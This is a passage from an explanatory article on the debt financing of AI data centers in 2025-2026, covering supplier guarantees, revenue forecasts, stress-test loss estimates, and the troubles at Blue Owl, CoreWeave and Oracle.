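Only $2 billion of the $20 billion came from Nvidia and returned to it through chip sales. The other $18 billion came from outsiders who thought the deal was worth the risk, although Nvidia's equity may have reassured them because it takes losses before the lenders do. Whether the demand is real depends on whether xAI can pay the rent from what its own customers spend, which Nvidia's sales figures don't show.

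Kedrosky did not think such deals were fraudulent. He told Krugman that Nvidia was trying to lock up the market so that customers wouldn't consider chips from Google or AMD. The side effect was an "impression of much more demand than there is". Arun was also fairly relaxed about suppliers financing their customers, since this happens in many industries. He was more concerned that AI companies had promised purchases years ahead without the cash to pay for them.

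Hoarding makes demand even harder to judge. Power connections are scarce, so companies reserve sites before they know whether they will need them. Kedrosky described firms that buy land with access to power only in the hope of selling it to a data-center builder. He also said the utility AEP had bought 700 megawatts of power for data centers that never arrived and was trying to sell it. The long queue for power that a lender sees may include several companies' reservations for the same future customers.

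By 2026, suppliers were relying more on guarantees, which require no cash upfront. Nvidia promised to pay for up to $6.3 billion of CoreWeave's unsold capacity through 2032. Broadcom, which helps make Google's chips, agreed to cover losses on $30 billion of the Anthropic chip debt. Most of those notes pay 5.75 percent, while the $4.5 billion without Broadcom's support pays 8.5 percent. Epoch AI points out that the lenders without this support are also last in line for repayment, so the guarantee accounts for only part of the difference.

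In August 2026, Nvidia (2026) announced partnerships with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure. Roytburg (2026) reported in Fortune that most of the money will come from outside investors, which limits Nvidia's own risk. Nvidia kept an option to guarantee up to $125 billion. Axios' *Nvidia's AI revolution will be securitized* (2026) pointed out that older Nvidia chips had shown some value as collateral, but that the plan assumes steady demand for computing.

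That month Nvidia also guaranteed up to $105 billion of the value of data centers that SB Energy is building for OpenAI. The guarantee covers the buildings and power equipment but not Nvidia's chips, according to Data Gravity. Nvidia knows more than anyone about what its chips will be worth, so its decision to exclude them is mild evidence for Kedrosky's view of the collateral.

Guarantees like these protect a lender well if one customer fails, but less well if demand for AI falls generally, because Nvidia would have to pay just as its own chip sales were shrinking.

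### Will there be enough revenue?

When Krugman asked whether data centers would earn enough to justify the investment, Kedrosky said the prospects were poor. He dismissed forecasts that assume AI will capture a tenth of the world's wages, arguing that cheap AI would push down the price of the work it replaced. He also doubted that billions of people would pay for subscriptions when a small model might run on their phones for free.

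Revenue then grew far faster than this suggested. Anthropic's annualized revenue, usually a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve, rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion by the following May, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI's had passed $25 billion by February. Much of the demand came from agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, and that demand changed Thompson's mind about the bubble. It also benefited Anthropic's lenders, who had committed much of their money before the surge.

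In March 2026, Kedrosky argued that the surge might not last. Thompson summarized it as a possible "sugar high", in which revenue jumps while programmers adopt coding agents and slows once most of them have. Kedrosky had already asked Krugman where the rest of the demand would come from, since not everyone on earth would be writing software. Anthropic's growth up to May doesn't show whether he was right, because a jump in revenue looks the same at first whether or not it will fade. In December, Fortune carried a report that OpenAI's revenue growth was stagnating, which fits his forecast, though OpenAI's customers could also have moved to a rival.

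Spending was still far ahead of the labs' sales. Thompson cited a forecast of more than $700 billion in private AI spending for 2026, about ten times the two companies' combined annualized revenue. The gap is less alarming than it looks, because data centers earn money over several years and hyperscalers have other businesses that use them. But Schmedders reports that the research firm Gartner tried to allow for the longer period and still projected that AI revenue through 2030 would fall $4.9 trillion short of what data-center owners need to cover their costs and earn a decent return.

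Kedrosky's 2025 argument included the claim that language models were near a technical dead end, which has proved wrong. By July 2026, Anthropic's model Fable had helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous algebra problem that had been open for more than eighty years. The mathematician Terence Tao noted that brute force was very unlikely to have found it. Kedrosky's argument about overbuilding, which he restated in March, doesn't depend on language models being near a dead end.

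Some kinds of AI progress would make the debt harder to repay. If a lab finds a way to do the same work with far fewer chips, its customers benefit, but the owners of existing chips may lose money. Gradient Flow's *AI Can Win While Data Centers Lose* describes a milder way for them to lose money, in which healthy, growing customers trim their orders or negotiate lower prices.

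## How could a bust spread, and what did the market stress of 2026 show?

If AI customers reduced their orders and some data centers could no longer pay their lenders, the damage would depend on who held the loans and how they had raised their own money. Kedrosky thought the losses would spread well beyond technology companies. Private credit funds, pension savers and small investors in property funds could lose money. Falling share prices, an end to the construction boom and a shortage of capital elsewhere could then hurt people with no stake in a data center.

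In 2026, investors rushed to withdraw from funds run by Blue Owl, the firm behind Hyperion's financing, and the bonds of CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, fell to prices typical of companies close to default.

### Funds and the savers behind them

Stefan Hepp, who teaches at the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, used a stress test to trace where the losses would fall, and he describes it in the school's *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?*. He counted about $520 billion of hyperscaler bonds, $250 billion of loans to particular projects, $200 billion of private credit, $60 billion of asset-backed securities and $35 billion of loans secured on GPUs and other equipment. He estimated that lenders would permanently lose $60 billion to $140 billion in a severe downturn.

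Private credit funds and specialist AI-infrastructure funds would lose first, because they hold the riskier claims. They would pass the losses on to their investors, mainly pension plans and endowments.

The highest loss in Hepp's range is about 13 percent of the debt he counted, but 70 percent of the private credit. The funds would not bear all of it, but a loss that is manageable for the financial system could still ruin a fund with too much data center debt. Carlyle, a large private lender, said in October 2026 that lenders should set concentration limits before the buildout accelerated further, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *CoreWeave's Debt Stress Tests Private Credit's AI Financing Boom* (2026). AI companies accounted for more than a third of private credit deals in 2025, according to a report summarized by the blog US Press Corps (2026).

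Kedrosky was also concerned about small investors who own data centers without realizing it. A real estate investment trust owns buildings and passes most of the rent to its shareholders. If its shares trade on an exchange, the price falls as soon as investors doubt the tenants, and the trust then struggles to fund new buildings by selling more shares. An interval fund lets investors withdraw money only at set times, and usually only up to a cap, because it can't sell its loans or buildings quickly.

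Such funds estimate the value of their assets, and the estimates can be out of date. Suppose a fund reports assets of $10 billion that are worth only $9 billion. If investors holding 40 percent of the shares leave at the reported value, they take $4 billion and the others are left with $5 billion, about 7 percent less than their fair share. If the fund caps withdrawals at 5 percent of shares, the others lose only about 0.6 percent. The cap limits the loss for those who stay, but every investor still has a reason to ask for their money early.

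### Share prices, spending and construction

Shareholders could lose far more than lenders. Hepp assumed that AI-related shares would fall by $10 trillion to $14 trillion, which he called an illustration, not a forecast. Households that feel poorer spend less. If American households bore the whole loss and cut their annual spending by a fairly conventional three cents for each dollar lost, spending would fall by $300 billion to $420 billion, or about 1 percent of GDP. The real effect would be smaller because foreigners own some of the shares.

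If companies cut capital spending, builders and equipment makers would lose revenue first. A BIS report quoted by Fortune (2026) warned that many borrowers in the supply chain "could struggle to replace lost revenue and service their debt". Growth would slow even if spending only levelled off, because AI investment adds to growth only while it is rising. If that investment were 3 percent of GDP and fell by half, the drop would directly take 1.5 percentage points off growth. But chip imports would fall too, so the loss to American output might be closer to half a point.

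Other companies lose before any bust because they compete with data centers for capital. AI infrastructure accounted for nearly 30 percent of net new borrowing in the US investment-grade bond market in 2025, according to Investment Executive's *The AI buildout has entered its debt era*. Some economists worry that AI borrowing also competes with government debt. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, discussed the subject on the CFR podcast *Could the AI Debt Problem Create the Next Financial Crisis?* A bust should eventually free some of this capital. But lenders with heavy losses may lend less to everyone, and a manufacturer that cancelled a factory in 2025 would still have lost the years in between.

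### How could losses reach banks and insurers?

The BIS note of March 2026 points out that off-balance-sheet deals tie the hyperscalers more closely to private credit funds and insurers, while banks provide funding lines to the vehicles. Trouble could start when a vehicle can't refinance, when private lenders pull back in a downturn, or when a guarantee comes due. The note doesn't estimate how much banks or insurers could lose.

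Hepp expects traditional insurers to take fairly small permanent losses because they mostly hold senior debt, which borrowers repay first. The market value of that debt could still fall a lot. Insurers owned by private equity firms are more exposed because they hold some of the riskier investments.

Viral Acharya, an economist at New York University, is more worried about banks. In an article quoted in Econbrowser's *Private Credit, AI, and Financial Stability*, he predicts that private equity firms under stress would draw on their bank credit lines rather than raise new equity. A bank has little at stake in a credit line until the borrower uses it. In a crisis many borrowers draw on theirs at once, and the bank ends up lending heavily to firms it would rather avoid. Banks may therefore still lose money later, even if lenders outside the banking system take the first losses.

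### Why a repeat of 2008 looks unlikely

In 2008, many financial firms ran out of cash because they had funded long-term assets with short-term borrowing that their creditors refused to renew. Hepp writes that many AI-infrastructure lenders don't depend heavily on short-term borrowing. Axios' *Blue Owl hoots and private credit hollers* (2026) points out that investors in a private credit fund can't freely withdraw their money. But the funds have no deposit insurance and no access to emergency loans from the Federal Reserve.

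Another reason the crisis was so destructive is that investors had borrowed to buy claims that already depended on borrowed money. Suppose a $100 pool of mortgages has a $10 slice that absorbs the first losses, and an investor buys that slice with $1 of its own and $9 of borrowed money. A 1 percent loss on the mortgages wipes out the investor's $1, and any further loss falls on the lender.

In November 2025, Naked Capitalism compared the rush to finance data centers with the last phase of subprime lending. It had seen no evidence of this layering, but cautioned that this did not rule it out. Without such layering, credit bubbles usually lead at worst to a deep, long recession, as in Japan, rather than a near-collapse of the banking system.

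A small amount of layering has since become visible. In December 2026, banks offered a CoreWeave vehicle's loan to managers of collateralized loan obligations, according to 金融界's *CoreWeave以Meta GPU租约抵押寻求43亿美元贷款 收益率7.6%* (2026). These obligations are funds that buy loans mostly with borrowed money, so one set of debts supports another. The loan was for only about $4 billion, and such funds normally spread their money across many borrowers. There is far less layering than in 2008, but Investment Executive reports that the Bank of Canada has warned of growing leverage among non-bank lenders generally.

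Nobody has a full count of who holds which risks. Hepp's $200 billion figure for private credit is his own estimate, and he found no reliable way to measure suppliers' guarantees. A pension plan might own Meta shares, stakes in an infrastructure fund and a private credit fund, and an insurer's bonds, and treat them as separate risks even though all four depend on demand for AI computing.

Private loans rarely trade, so losses would probably emerge over months or years through lower valuations, delayed projects and quiet restructurings. This makes a sudden panic less likely, but it also means a calm private credit market is weak evidence that the loans are good.

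### Blue Owl limits withdrawals

Kedrosky saw an early warning in December 2025, when the Financial Times reported that Blue Owl had pulled out of talks to invest in a Michigan data center for Oracle. He told Axios, in *Why Oracle keeps sparking AI-bubble fears* (2025), that these were "the clanging bells" and that a "broader repricing of risk" would spread to other companies. Oracle replied that its talks were on schedule and did not involve Blue Owl.

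Two months later, Blue Owl began to have trouble with its own investors. One of its smaller funds, OBDC II, had let them withdraw up to 5 percent of its value each quarter. In February 2026 the firm ended those withdrawals and began returning money on its own schedule, starting with 30 percent of investors' capital. Bank of America analysts quoted in Financial Planning's *Blue Owl anxiety rattles $1.8T private credit market* argued that a fund returning so much cash shouldn't count as closed. Paying out that much under the old limit would have taken about a year and a half, but investors could no longer choose when to withdraw their money.

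Blue Owl sold loans to raise cash. INSEAD Knowledge's *When Patient Capital Meets Impatient Investors* calls this a forced sale of the fund's best assets. The investment writer Swedroe, in *Blue Owl, OBDC II, and the Private Credit Panic That Wasn’t*, replies that institutions were willing to buy the loans, so investors were withdrawing out of fear, not because of bad lending. Both could be right, because a fund that gets a good price for its best loans still keeps the weaker ones.

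In April, investors asked to withdraw about $5.4 billion from two larger Blue Owl funds. The requests came to 21.9 percent of one fund and 40.7 percent of the other. Both funds enforced a 5 percent limit on withdrawals, so investors in the first got back about 23 cents of each dollar they requested, and those in the second about 12 cents. No major private credit manager had faced requests on this scale, according to Bloomberg's *Blue Owl Reels as Investors Who Fueled Its Growth Now Want Out* (2026).

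Data-center loans don't seem to have caused the rush. AllMind AI attributes the pressure to the funds' large exposure to software companies and to rapid sales of the funds to individuals. It suggests that Blue Owl's data centers, including Hyperion, might offset losses on software.

The episode supports Kedrosky's concern about funds that are hard to leave, but it doesn't show that AI debt had gone bad. It also weakens the claim that private funds can't suffer runs, because investors did try to run and limits on withdrawals stopped them. Those limits probably also reduced the wider damage, since funds that didn't have to find all the cash had less need to draw on banks or sell loans at any price.

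The trouble could still have spread from lenders to AI. Blue Owl had raised $64 billion of debt for data-center projects in 2025, according to The Information (2026), which warned that the firm's difficulties could slow funding to developers. A lender's losses on software loans can therefore reduce funding for data centers, even if the data-center projects are sound.

### CoreWeave's bonds collapse

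Investors were becoming choosier before the autumn. In July, Ma (2026) reported in *The AI boom is increasingly built on debt* that demand for hyperscalers' bonds was plunging just as the companies sold more. By mid-2026 the hyperscalers had issued about $170 billion, compared with $121 billion in all of 2025.

In June, CoreWeave sold $1.25 billion of bonds that yielded 9.675 percent. By mid-October, some of its bonds yielded 15 to 16 percent, and the June issue had fallen below 80 cents on the dollar, a common threshold for distress. Holders of the June issue had lost more than $250 million on paper.

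Phillips and Peck (2026), in *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market*, couldn't identify a clear trigger. On October 14, the day CoreWeave's shares fell 15.5 percent, a high inflation figure had briefly pushed the yield on ten-year US government bonds above 5.3 percent. CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, told staff that markets sometimes misunderstand new kinds of technology companies.

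The cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt kept rising. The price of credit default swaps on the debt, which pay out if the company defaults, reached a record 1,314 basis points on November 25, according to Prior (2026) in Foreign Policy Journal. At that price, insuring $10 million of debt costs $1.314 million a year. If creditors recover 40 percent after a default, the usual assumption, the price implies an annual default rate of 0.1314 ÷ 0.6, or about 22 percent. Over five years, the chance of default is 1 − e^(−0.219 × 5), or about 67 percent. The true odds are probably lower, because sellers of the swaps also charge for taking the risk.

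Prior reports that CoreWeave's third-quarter revenue rose 168 percent from a year earlier to $3.66 billion, and that it had $132.5 billion of orders. But it paid $846 million in interest, or 23 percent of its revenue, and lost $709 million. This fits Kedrosky's view that the financing can fail even if people want the technology.

The selloff also threatened CoreWeave's landlords. *Coreweave是否会引爆美国垃圾债市场？*, an article by 董 on the Chinese business site Wallstreetcn, describes a Morgan Stanley report that listed 20 junk-rated bonds, each financing a data-center project. CoreWeave's rent supports seven of them, worth $14.1 billion, or 31 percent of the total. If CoreWeave stopped paying, those landlords would have to find new tenants or default on their bonds.

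The yield investors demanded depended heavily on the tenant. In late September, before the worst of the selloff, bonds that relied on CoreWeave paid about 4 percentage points above the benchmark, compared with 1.5 points for Amazon. A bond that relied on SoftBank, the Japanese investment company, paid 4.5 points. Having CoreWeave as the tenant mattered less when a building was nearly finished. One of the seven bonds, for a project due to be completed in October, traded above its face value.

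Oracle was a bigger worry because it owed much more. It had nearly $130 billion of debt and $260 billion of leases that had not started, according to figures from the technology writer Ed Zitron in Fortune. In October the price of insuring its debt rose by 36 basis points in two days, to 288. That price implies about a 21 percent chance of default within five years, by the same calculation as for CoreWeave.

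Oracle's credit rating was near the bottom of investment grade. Many institutions can't hold bonds rated below investment grade, so a downgrade to junk would force them to sell Oracle's debt. Deutsche Bank warned that this could spread the trouble to the main corporate bond market. Oracle had already sold $20 billion of stock in the quarter to August, which protects its lenders at its shareholders' expense.

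Damien Klassen, an Australian fund manager, expected a CoreWeave failure to do limited damage, arguing in MacroBusiness' *CoreWeave* (2026) that its data centers would keep operating. This is plausible while demand for computing is strong, since a new owner could buy the chips cheaply and serve the same customers. His argument is much less reassuring if CoreWeave fails because demand has fallen.

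Share prices fell most in technology. In mid-October, *Who's Really Paying for the AI Boom?* (Thoelcke, 2026) warned that the easy-money phase might be over. Between then and late November, when *CoreWeave Can Now Borrow at 7% With Meta's Name on the Loan* (Ehsan, 2026) described preparations for a new loan, the Nasdaq 100 fell about 12 percent and the S&P 500 about 7 percent. The Russell 2000, an index of smaller American companies, fell only 2 percent. Investors had marked down AI and technology companies without showing much fear of a general slump.

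### Who could still raise money?

In early December, CoreWeave borrowed $4.35 billion for six years through a special purpose vehicle, and investors placed orders for more than $10 billion, according to 金融界's *认购订单超100亿美元！CoreWeave(CRWV.US)完成43.5亿美元贷款，凭Meta合同与AI芯片担保获投资级定价* (2026). The vehicle pledged the chips CoreWeave is using to serve Meta, so the loan got an investment-grade rating even though CoreWeave is rated junk. It yielded about 7.5 percent, less than half the yield on CoreWeave's unsecured bonds.

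CoreWeave still got worse terms than before, paying 3 percentage points above the benchmark rate, compared with 2.25 points on its investment-grade loan in March. Each such loan also sets aside good contracts and chips for one group of lenders, which leaves less for the unsecured bondholders if the company fails. This may explain part of the gap between the two yields.

CoreWeave had not defaulted, so its bondholders' losses were still on paper. Banks were still offering its loans to insurers, which suggests the selloff had not scared insurers away from secured AI debt. Acharya's scenario would require many funds and companies to run short of cash at the same time, and the events of 2026 did not test it.

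Kedrosky had expected the repricing to spread, and it did raise borrowing costs for others, but lenders kept financing projects with strong customers. This fits the view of Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, who told Axios in December 2025 that the market was becoming more rational. He thought the bubble had always been in Oracle, CoreWeave and to some extent OpenAI, and that it was deflating.

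On November 19, 2026, Anthropic sold about $81 billion of stock in the largest initial public offering on record, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. That is more than twice the $34.5 billion of debt behind its leased Google chips, and the cash makes those lenders more likely to get their rent. The sale is also an extreme case of the concentration of capital that Kedrosky described.

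The shares fell below their offer price within a week but were about 45 percent above it by December 4, according to Fortune. Investors were still willing to fund AI, but they were much warier of the indebted companies that rent out the chips. The price of insuring CoreWeave's debt reached its record six days after Anthropic's sale.
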